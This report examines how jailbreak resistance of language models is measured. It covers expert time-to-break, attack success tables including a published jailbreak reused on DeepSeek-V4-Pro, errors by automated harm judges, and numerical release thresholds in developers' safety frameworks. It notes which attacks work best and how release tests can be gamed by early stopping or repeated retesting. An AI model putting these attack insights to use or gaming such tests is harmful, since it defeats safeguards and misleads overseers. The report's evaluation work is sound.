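The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to break a model. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of harmful request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The 40-fold figure compares only two models, although Computer Weekly's description of a rise from minutes to several hours "across multiple model generations" sounds like a steady trend.

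Based on breach times of 10 minutes and 7 hours, the second model was probably harder to break, but two times are little evidence of how much harder. If each comes from a single successful effort, and every hour of work is equally likely to produce a breach, chance alone can make the times very different. The 95% interval for the ratio of the models' expected breach times would then run from 1.1 to about 1,600. If several teams had worked independently on each model, their results could be combined in a survival estimate.

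The time needed to break a model also depends on what the attacker asks for. Davies reports 5 hours for help with biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Openly downloadable models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Safeguards did not improve automatically as models became more capable, since capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

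The time experts need to breach a model depends on the experts as much as on the model. The institute's team took six hours with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, slightly less than the seven hours Davies reported in 2025. Safeguards might have stopped improving, but the team had also had several more months to practice and build tools. To separate the two explanations, the institute could test an old model and a new one with the same tools and the same group of people, none of whom had worked on either model.

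The expert time needed for a breach also falls sharply once somebody publishes a method. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Without a jailbreak, the model refused every harmful request they sent.

| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak already published for an older DeepSeek model | 15 minutes | 100% |
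| First new attack | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Second new attack | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The fastest attack was also the most successful because it reused a method someone else had already developed. The 15 minutes include the time to reuse that method but not the time to invent it. If a developer had measured how long it took to invent an attack on the older model and relied on that time as a deterrent, the protection would have lasted only until the method appeared on social media. DeepSeek can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so those will remain easy to breach.

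The table also shows why testers should report time and success rate together. "Broken in 150 minutes" could describe an attack that then works on almost every request, as it does here, or one that works once in a hundred tries. FAR.AI's 75% requirement partly solves this problem by counting only attacks that reach a minimum success rate.

### A safe number of samples

Dollars and hours measure the search for an attack that works on many requests. A developer may also want to know how many times someone would have to send one prompt to get an unsafe answer. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, call this number the time to unsafe sampling, T. If responses are independent and each has the same probability p of being unsafe, the mean of T is 1/p.

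If a prompt has a p of one in a million, 10 responses will almost certainly all be safe and give no useful estimate of T. Davidov and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound L, which T should reach or exceed for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%, rather than estimating T itself.

If p were known, the probability that T is at least L would be (1 − p)^(L−1), the chance that the first L − 1 responses are all safe. With a p of 0.1%, this stays above 90% up to an L of 106. The mean of T is 1,000 responses, so a limit based on the mean would be far too high for 90% confidence.

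Since p is unknown, the researchers train a statistical model to predict from the text of a prompt how soon an unsafe response will appear. Its predictions may be wrong, so they check them on a separate set of calibration prompts. They sample responses to each prompt until one is unsafe or they reach the maximum set for that prompt, and estimate how often unsafe responses arrive before the predicted bound. Then they choose the highest bounds for which that happens on no more than 10% of prompts.

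Researchers can test a bound only on prompts whose maximum number of responses is at least that high. If a tenth of the prompts have a maximum of at least 1,000, the researchers count each of those ten times when testing a bound of 1,000, to represent the other prompts. They set the maximums before sampling, because stopping early on prompts that looked safe would bias the result.

The guarantee holds even if the statistical model predicts badly or each response depends on the ones before, as in an adaptive attack. But it can be loose, because the published formula subtracts a margin that grows with the largest weight and shrinks with the number of calibration prompts. With 10,000 prompts and no weights above 1, a 90% target becomes a guarantee of about 85%, at 95% confidence. With weights of up to 10, the guarantee is only about 65%. Davidov and colleagues therefore choose the maximums to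 keep the weights small.

They suggest that developers could use the bounds to set usage limits or add stronger checks for risky prompts. A service might, for instance, stop a user from regenerating an answer more than L − 1 times. This limit would suit ordinary users, whose prompts resemble the calibration set. But an attacker could look for the 10% of prompts on which the bound is too high, and the guarantee doesn't cover prompts chosen that way.

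## Errors by the judge: a human audit of 6,642 outputs

The rates, curves and costs in the earlier sections all depend on a judge, which is usually a program because people can't read hundreds of thousands of responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared several automated judges with human readers and concluded that the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. In one comparison, correcting for judge errors moved best-of-N jailbreaking from the most successful attack to the least.

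### What people labeled

The researchers picked 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and sent them to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five attacks: repeated plain requests, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, and best-of-N. An automated judge called StrongREJECT flagged responses as harmful, and people then labeled 6,642 of the flagged responses.

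The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything from 3 (partial compliance) upward counted as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. The scale measures willingness to help, so instructions that would fail in practice could still score a 5.

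Human raters judged 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless.) Human raters therefore rejected nearly four out of five of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts in this sample.

Schwinn and colleagues next tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labeled responses. Half were harmful, so guessing would score 50%, and the judges averaged about 57%. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's. Changing the score at which a judge calls a response harmful would not have helped much. For one judge and one model, a random harmful response outscored a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

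### Why the sample was hard

The audited responses were harder to judge than most, so these results don't mean that judges get half of all responses wrong. Most responses to an attack are refusals, which are easy to judge, and the researchers left them out to save their labeling budget. They also selected responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, which made the sample harder for the other judges because judges tend to make the same mistakes. On responses that all the other judges had got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%.

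Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful, 800 are harmless but look suspicious, and 9,000 are plain refusals. A judge flags half of the harmful responses, half of the suspicious ones and none of the refusals. On a balanced sample of harmful and suspicious responses, this judge is right half the time. On all 10,000, it is right 95% of the time. But only 100 of the 500 responses it flags are harmful, and the measured attack success rate is 5% when the true rate is 2%. The headline overstates how often judges err, but their errors can still badly distort the estimated rate.

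Scores are much better on other human-labeled samples. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that HarmBench's classifier agreed with people on 90% of 596 responses, although those responses came from the set that HarmBench's developers had used to validate it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges using two human-labeled sets. HarmBench's classifier scored 88% on one of them. The best judge, JADES, reached 92% accuracy on the first set and 95% on the second, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of harmless responses. JADES's developers had created the first set, so the second is the fairer test.

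Accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. Mu's second set has 330 responses, 73 of them harmful, and leaves out explicit refusals. A judge that labeled every response harmless would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but about 30 of the 85 responses it flagged were harmless.

The audit by Schwinn and colleagues also can't show how many breaches StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labeled the responses it had passed as safe. The audit measures StrongREJECT's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, but not its true positive rate (TPR) or false positive rate (FPR). Testers need both rates to work out the true breach rate.

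### From the true rate to the reported rate

Let a be the true share of responses that are breaches. The judge flags a fraction TPR of the breaches and a fraction FPR of the harmless responses, which make up the remaining 1 − a. The expected reported rate is therefore

R = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally unsafe systems look different. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. It nevertheless reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply the following error rates:

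| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True breach rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more breaches on System A and raises more false alarms on System B, but its accuracy doesn't show this difference. Similar differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which both a rule and a GPT-4 judge often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a breach, but rarely made this error on other models. Error rates can also differ between attacks, because those that add strings of random characters may produce more garbled answers, which some judges count as harmful.

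The formula also shows that the judge overstates the breach rate when the true rate a is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), because false alarms then outnumber missed breaches. With a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 5%, that threshold is 25%, and a model with no breaches would have a measured rate of 5%.

If a judge reports a very low rate, such as 0.1%, its FPR on those responses can't be much higher than that. The danger is then that it misses breaches. A judge that raises no false alarms but catches only 6% of breaches would report 0.1% for a model whose true rate is 1.7%.

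### Working backward

Testers who know both error rates can solve the formula for a. Writing it as R = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a, then subtracting FPR and dividing, gives

a = (R − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is from measurements that contain errors.

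If a judge with an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 85% gives a breach rate of 6%, the true rate is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 1.25%. About 82% of the reported breaches are false alarms. This estimate is very sensitive to the FPR. If the FPR were 4%, the true rate would be about 2.5%, and if it were 6%, the true rate would be zero. Above 6%, the formula gives a negative number, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

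Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For single attempts, this removes the false alarms but doesn't add the missed breaches. In the example, it would give 1.06% instead of 1.25%.

Precision also depends on how common breaches are, so testers can't apply a figure measured on one sample to another. The judge in the example has a precision of 94% when half the responses are breaches and 18% when 1.25% are. If a tester measured 94% on a balanced sample and applied it to the 6% of responses the judge flagged, the corrected breach rate would be 5.7%, more than four times the true rate of 1.25%.

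### False alarms over many tries

False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts in the same way as real breaches. If the judge wrongly flags each harmless response with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in k responses is 1 − (1 − f)^k. These are the shares of goals that would appear breached on a model that never fails:

| Attempts per goal | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
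|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

With an FPR of 1%, the perfectly safe model has the same results as the imaginary Model A, which had a real breach probability of 1% on every goal, so no one could tell them apart from the counts alone. In practice the false alarms may come mostly from a few goals whose harmless answers look suspicious, and then fewer goals would appear breached.

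Testers can't correct an ASR@k by using the Rogan–Gladen formula with error rates for single responses. For the perfectly safe model after 100 attempts, with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 85%, the formula would raise the 63% to 74%, although the true rate is 0%. Testers have to apply the correction before combining the attempts, or use error rates for the whole procedure of making 100 attempts and looking for a flag.

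To keep false alarms below 1% of goals at 10,000 attempts per goal, a judge's FPR would have to be about one in a million. By the rule of three, validating that rate would take about three million responses labeled harmless, with no false alarms among them. Reading the flagged responses is much less work. Hughes and colleagues did this for best-of-N, so their success rates don't depend on an automated judge's false alarms.

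This matters for the claim that best-of-N falls to last place. Multiplying by precision treats each breached goal as if it had only one flagged response. If precision is 20% and the errors are independent, one flagged response has a 20% chance of being a real breach, but the chance that at least one is real rises to 67% with five and 89% with ten. Schwinn and colleagues make this point when they advise testers to collect several flagged responses per goal, but the correction behind the new ranking omits it.

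*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) did use the probability that at least one response was a real breach. Repeated sampling remained highly effective by that measure, because most runs contained several harmful responses. The two papers share some authors. The disagreement is partly about whether the judge's errors are independent, since ten flagged responses to one request may all contain the same harmless phrase that misleads the judge. Best-of-N's fall to last place shows how much a ranking can depend on the judge and the correction, but it isn't good evidence that the attack is weak.

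### Different judges, different rates

Gao's 596 responses show how widely judges can disagree. People labeled about 45% of them harmful. Gao ran HarmBench's classifier on the same responses, along with three small general-purpose models instructed to answer yes or no. The error rates and reported rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Reported rate | Reported rate × precision |
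|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 0.6% | 3% | 3% |

The precision correction works well for the classifier, which misses very little. It barely helps with the two Qwen models, which miss most of the breaches even though their precision is about 90%. Gao didn't tune the instructions, so better wording might have helped, and larger models might do better too. But a developer who used the smallest judge would have reported a breach rate of 3%, when people found 45%.

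The gap was even wider for the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, which had a success rate of 96.0% under the keyword rule and 2.7% under the language-model judge. Under a third judge, a trained classifier, the rate was 62.7%. The attack ranked first of eight under the rule and the classifier, and last under the language model. But the language model was more lenient than the classifier on an attack based on fictional scenarios, counting it as successful 37.3% of the time, while the classifier never did.

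The researchers sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times. The keyword rule found at least one breach on 100% of goals, the classifier on 80% and the language-model judge on 50%. An informal manual check put the share at about 42%, which supports the language-model judge over the keyword rule, but the person checking had no fixed criteria. The language-model judge had also helped create some of the attacks it judged. One of these, a persuasion attack, ranked first under that judge at 52.7% but scored 6.7% with the classifier.

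Ready-made testing tools have the same problem. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a free program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. Most of its judges are fixed rules, such as searches for certain phrases. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models and had Grok 4.1 judge the same responses. Garak's verdicts differed from Grok's on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in one.

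The researchers used a third judge, GPT-5.2, to decide which verdicts were right in those 22 categories. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time, although Garak's rules did better in four categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses. Grok's 89% therefore measures agreement with another model, and any mistake that Grok and GPT-5.2 shared would count as a correct answer.

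Erez and colleagues also put error bars of up to 33 percentage points on the success rates. The width of each bar is the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. This assumes the worst case, that every disagreement shifts the rate in the same direction. False alarms and missed breaches usually cancel out to some extent, so the actual error may be much smaller. The bars also leave out errors by GPT-5.2 and the uncertainty from testing a limited number of prompts.

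### Checking a judge

The error rates in the correction are estimates too, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this into account. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[R(1 − R)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where n is the number of responses the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labeled to measure its errors.

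Suppose the 6% in the earlier example came from 10,000 independent responses, and people had labeled 200 harmless and 200 harmful ones to estimate the judge's error rates. If those rates were known exactly, the 95% interval around the corrected 1.25% would run from about 0.7% to 1.8%. With the uncertainty about the judge included, the interval runs from 0% to 5%, and judging another million responses would hardly narrow it.

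Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the FPR, because nearly all the responses are harmless. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set first, then choosing the mix of harmful and harmless examples that gives the narrowest interval. In this case, 395 harmless responses and 5 harmful ones would reduce the margin from 3.8 points to about 2.8.

When breaches are this rare, it is better to have people read the flagged responses and a sample of the others. The judge flagged 600 of the 10,000 responses. Suppose people read all 600 and find 106 real breaches, then read a random 500 of the 9,400 unflagged responses and find one. Scaling that one up to all 9,400 gives about 19 missed breaches, for an estimated total of 125, or 1.25%. The exact interval for one in 500 puts the rate among these 10,000 responses between about 1.1% and 2.1%. Using the same 1,100 human labels to estimate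 the judge's error rates would give an interval from 0% to about 3%.

Testers are most tempted to skip the sample of unflagged responses, because almost all of them are refusals. Without that sample, this team would report 1.06% and not know whether the judge had missed ten breaches or a thousand. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend that people label a representative sample of all responses as well as the cases where judges disagree.

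Requiring several flagged responses before counting a goal as breached takes less work, but it can miss real breaches. For a model that never fails and a judge with an FPR of 1%, requiring two flags within 100 attempts reduces the share of goals that appear breached from 63% to 26%, and requiring three reduces it to 8%. A perfect judge would produce the same percentages for goals with a real p of 1%, so the rule excludes rare breaches as effectively as rare false alarms. Extra flagged responses are more useful as material for human review.

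Schwinn and colleagues also published a list of the 41 requests that judges handled best. Their average accuracy on those requests rose to 70%. A test on that list would be easier to score, but it would cover fewer kinds of harm. Requests for subtle propaganda, for instance, may be hard to judge but still important to test.

### One set of error rates is not enough

Labeling is expensive, so testers may want to measure a judge's errors on one model and apply the results to others. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of harmful responses changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when those error rates change.

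Suppose the true breach rate is 4% for Model C and 2% for Model D. The judge catches 85% of breaches on both, but its false positive rate is 2% on Model C and 6% on Model D, perhaps because Model D writes longer refusals.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Reported rate | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Corrected with Model C's error rates | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 4.0% | 2.0% |

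The reported rates rank the models in the wrong order, and the borrowed correction makes the mistake look worse. Fiedler found a real case in which language models graded exam answers and the corrected scores ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any such mismatch. An error of one percentage point in the FPR shifts a low corrected rate by about 1.25 points if the difference is 0.8, and by about ten points if it is 0.1. Fiedler advises reporting this difference for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting a corrected comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance separately for each model and each attack. That would mean 20 sets of error rates for the audit's four models and five attacks, which is a good reason to test fewer combinations and label them properly.

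### Why more judges add little

A language-model judge can give different verdicts on identical responses, as Claude did in Larsen's tests. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes running the judge several times and counting a breach only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes many chance errors. With five verdicts, a borderline response that the judge flags half the time has only a 3% chance of counting as a breach. But a real breach that the judge flags 85% of the time would count only 44% of the time. A harmless response that the judge always wrongly flags would still count as a breach.

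Using different judges should deal with consistent mistakes if each judge makes different ones. With three independent judges, each with an FPR of 5%, a majority would wrongly flag only 0.7% of harmless responses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but pairs of judges made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If false alarms were equally correlated, the majority in the example above would have an FPR of at least 2.9%.

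The design effect used earlier for repeated attempts also gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a ρ of 0.56, the three leading models are worth 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges, made from five open models with two sets of instructions each, had a ρ of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5. On a set of 300 comparisons about safety, the three leading models averaged 71% accuracy individually, and their majority vote scored 68%.

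Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and a panel of any size would be limited to 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 points. These tasks differ from red teaming, but Erez and colleagues found the same pattern with Garak's attacks: a majority of three judges scored 88.1%, and the best single judge scored 89.3%.

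Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing leading models with weaker open ones, whose errors were less similar. On general questions, the mixed panel of 11 provided as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone.

Disagreement within a panel can still help people decide which responses to read first, but unanimous verdicts need checking too. Schwinn and colleagues found several kinds of request on which the judges almost always agreed and were consistently wrong. A team that read only the disputed responses would miss those errors.

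## Turning rates into release decisions: numerical thresholds in safety frameworks

A breach rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, but a developer has to either release a model or hold it back. Many developers have published policies for making that decision when a model might help someone cause a catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. For ten months, xAI's policy set a numerical limit on how often its Grok models could answer dangerous questions, but left open most of the choices about how to calculate that rate.

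### One answer in twenty

xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, gave the threshold for a test of virology knowledge as "X%", with 15% as an example. In August, xAI (2025) published the finished *Risk Management Framework*, which used a different kind of limit. The company would deploy a model only if it had an "answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The queries came from an internal set of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry questions that xAI had developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The framework set no such limit for cyberattacks. Outside testers had found xAI's models less capable than human professionals at realistic hacking tasks, so the company relied on training the models to refuse clearly criminal requests.

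xAI (2025) kept the rule in its December revision, which also allows that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. The current version took effect on June 30, 2026, and in it xAI (2026) dropped the figure. The final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", with safety margins of unstated size.

While the rule was in force, xAI did not specify the number of questions, the number of attempts per question, the temperature, or who should judge the answers. A model just under the limit could be answering about 5% of the questions every time and never the others, or it could be answering any given question on about 5% of attempts. With ten independent attempts per question, the share of questions answered at least once would stay at about 5% in the first case but rise to about 40% in the second.

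AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also pointed out that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 in July 2026 suggest how much this matters. Timm and colleagues found that every model they tested refused nearly all plain requests about chemistry, so Grok would probably have met the old limit on those requests. But hundreds of their jailbreaks were universal for Grok in at least one domain.

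The rule also set no limit on how many of the harmless questions in xAI's set a model could refuse.

### How many clean responses are enough

A measured rate below 5% is weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%, especially in a small test. Under the rule of three, testers need about 3/p responses, all clean, to support an upper limit of p at 95% confidence. The exact number is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up, which is 59 for a limit of 5%. If the judge catches only 80% of breaches, a true rate of 5% will appear as 4%, so testers need to use 4% in the formula, which gives 74 responses.

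| Limit on p | Clean responses needed, perfect judge | Clean responses needed, judge that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,871 |

The responses should come from different questions, chosen at random from the kind the limit is meant to cover.

False alarms cause the opposite problem, because they can block the release of a safe model. FAR.AI's automated judge, which missed 23.6% of breaches, also wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses. Because of the missed breaches, testers would need 77 clean responses to support a 5% limit. If the rule allowed no flags, a model that never gave a harmful answer would fail that test about 83% of the time, unless people read the flagged responses before counting them.

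### Two ways to be wrong

A release rule can fail by approving an unsafe model or by blocking a safe one. Statisticians compare rules by calculating how likely a model is to pass at each possible true attack success rate. The table shows this calculation for three rules, assuming that responses are independent and the judge makes no errors.

| True breach rate | Fewer than 5 breaches in 100 | No breaches in 59 | At most 4 breaches in 181 |
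|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99.9% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 95% | 30% | 70% |
| 5% | 44% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 8% | 9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The rule in the first column is the simplest reading of xAI's limit for a test of 100 responses. A good model almost never fails it, but a model exactly at the limit passes 44% of the time, and a model at 8% still passes about one time in eleven. Requiring 59 clean responses makes such mistakes rare, but a model with a true rate of 1%, a fifth of the limit, then fails nearly half the time.

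The last rule permits a few breaches but requires three times as many responses. It is as strict as the 59-response rule at the 5% limit, and it passes 96% of models with a 1% breach rate. If the number of responses is fixed, moving the pass mark reduces one error but increases the other, so a developer needs more data to reduce both.

The right balance between the errors depends on how much harm each one does. If releasing an unsafe model would do 20 times as much damage as holding back a safe one, release makes sense only if the odds that the model is safe are at least 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

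A test at 95% confidence doesn't guarantee that probability. Imagine that half of all candidate models have a breach rate of 1%, which the developer considers safe, and half have a rate of 5%. After 59 clean responses, the probability that a model is one of the safe ones is

0.553 / (0.553 + 0.048) ≈ 92%

This is slightly too low for release. If nine in ten candidates were unsafe to begin with, the same clean run would leave the probability at only 56%. A developer with good reason to distrust a model, perhaps because its predecessor was easy to jailbreak, therefore needs a longer test.

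### Stopping early and trying again

Testers can let the results determine how many responses they collect, provided they set the stopping rule in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. After each response, testers update the odds between two possible breach rates, an acceptable 1% and an unacceptable 5%. A breach multiplies the odds in favor of 5% by 0.05/0.01, or 5. A clean response multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Testers stop when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction.

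The model passes after 72 clean responses with no breaches, and each breach adds 39 to the number of clean responses required. It fails if breaches come too quickly, for example if the second comes after six or fewer clean responses in total, or the third after 45 or fewer. Both error rates stay at about 5% or below. The test takes roughly 110 responses on average for a model with a 1% breach rate and 80 for one with a 5% rate, compared with 181 for the fixed test. Models with rates in between can take much longer.

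The stopping rule has to account for how often testers check the results. If they stopped as soon as the measured rate fell below 1 in 20, a model could pass by refusing the first question, and a model that answers half of all dangerous questions would have a 50% chance of doing so.

Repeating a failed test until the model passes has much the same effect. A model at 5% has a 4.8% chance of producing 59 clean responses in one test, but a 39% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests. If testers restart the count after every breach, they will get 59 clean responses in a row after about 390 responses on average, or about 5,000 for a model at 10%, twice the limit. Five thousand responses isn't many for an automated system. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts for its leaderboard, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

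Even honest retesting can let an unsafe model pass. A developer whose model fails will usually adjust the filters and test again, as it should, but each new version that is still unsafe gets another chance to pass by luck. If the questions stay the same, the developer may also have fixed only the responses to those questions.

Using new questions in every round solves the second problem. To solve the first, the developer can divide the permitted error among the rounds. If it plans five tests, it can allow each a 1% chance of passing an unsafe model, which keeps the overall chance below 5% but requires 90 clean responses per test instead of 59. If the number of rounds isn't fixed, it can allow 2.5% for the first test and halve the allowance for each new one, which also keeps the total below 5%. Either way, outsiders need to know about the failed tests, because they can't tell from a published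 pass whether it was the first attempt or the twentieth.

### From a breach rate to expected harm

These calculations don't show why the limit should be 5%. To choose a limit, a developer has to estimate how many attempts people will make and what happens after a breach.

If people make 1,000 hostile attempts a day and 0.2% of them succeed, they will cause an average of two breaches a day, or 730 a year. At xAI's old limit of 5%, the average would be 50 a day. These averages hold even if the attempts aren't independent, as long as the rate applies to the attempts people actually make. A rate measured on plain questions would be far too low if most attackers used jailbreaks.

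Two breaches a day might be tolerable if each one produced a clumsy phishing email. In August 2025, xAI was most concerned about events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. At two breaches a day, or 730 a year, the yearly risk of such an event would be about 0.07% if one breach in a million led to one, and about 7% if one in ten thousand did. This hundredfold difference depends on the chance that a breach leads to such an event, which no one can measure in a red-team test.

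A developer can also start from the harm it would accept and work back to a breach rate. At 1,000 attempts a day, one expected breach a year corresponds to a rate of 2.7 in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that level would take about 1.1 million test responses with no breaches. For the most dangerous requests, a developer therefore can't rely on a test with no breaches alone and needs safeguards that catch attackers before they succeed or still work after a breach.

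Account bans are one such safeguard. Suppose the provider has a chance d of detecting each failed attempt and closing the account. The chance that an attacker gets a breach before losing the account is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With a p of 0.2% and a d of 10%, this is about 2%, so the attacker would need an average of 50 accounts per breach. If the provider detects only one failed attempt in a hundred, the chance is 17%, or about six accounts per breach. If new accounts are free and the attacker can automate signing up, even 50 may not be much of an obstacle. If attackers kept making 1,000 attempts a day from new accounts, there would still be two breaches a day, so bans protect the public only to the extent that they deter attackers or slow them down.

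An attacker may also need more than one answer. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, someone who needs 20 separate answers would have to make about 10,000 attempts on average, which gives monitoring many more chances to catch them. Anthropic therefore worries most about jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate information on most questions in a domain. It protects Fable 5 with classifiers, later monitoring, access controls and the model's own safety training. A breach rate for the model alone leaves out most of these layers.

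### Numbers, required defenses and judgment

Most of this reasoning is not public. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches its "High" level of dangerous capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards that requires. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the directions for safeguards against misuse reasonable but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

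Anthropic used to tie each capability level to a set of required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has chapters on a safety roadmap and on Risk Reports, which outside reviewers may examine. In April, Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, to request such reviews.

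xAI's move from a number to judgment went in a similar direction. Its current framework takes its terminology and its four categories of risk from the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI promises to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and to release a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

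The best argument for a published number is that outsiders can show when a company has broken it, which they could hardly do with a promise to use good judgment. Besides the limit on restricted questions, xAI's August 2025 framework required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI soon released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and that AI Lab Watch noticed from the company's own documents that the release violated the framework. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* stresses that the honesty limit had no exceptions for a model's abilities or purpose.

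A number is useful in this way only if the company also publishes the result. According to the same critique, xAI did not disclose whether it had met the 1-in-20 limit. The critic also considered the thresholds "near-meaningless" because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. That objection is fair to raise against xAI's rule, which left unclear whether jailbreaks counted, but it is less persuasive against numerical limits in general. A company could specify the attacks, the attempts per question, the judge and the number of questions, and then publish the count.

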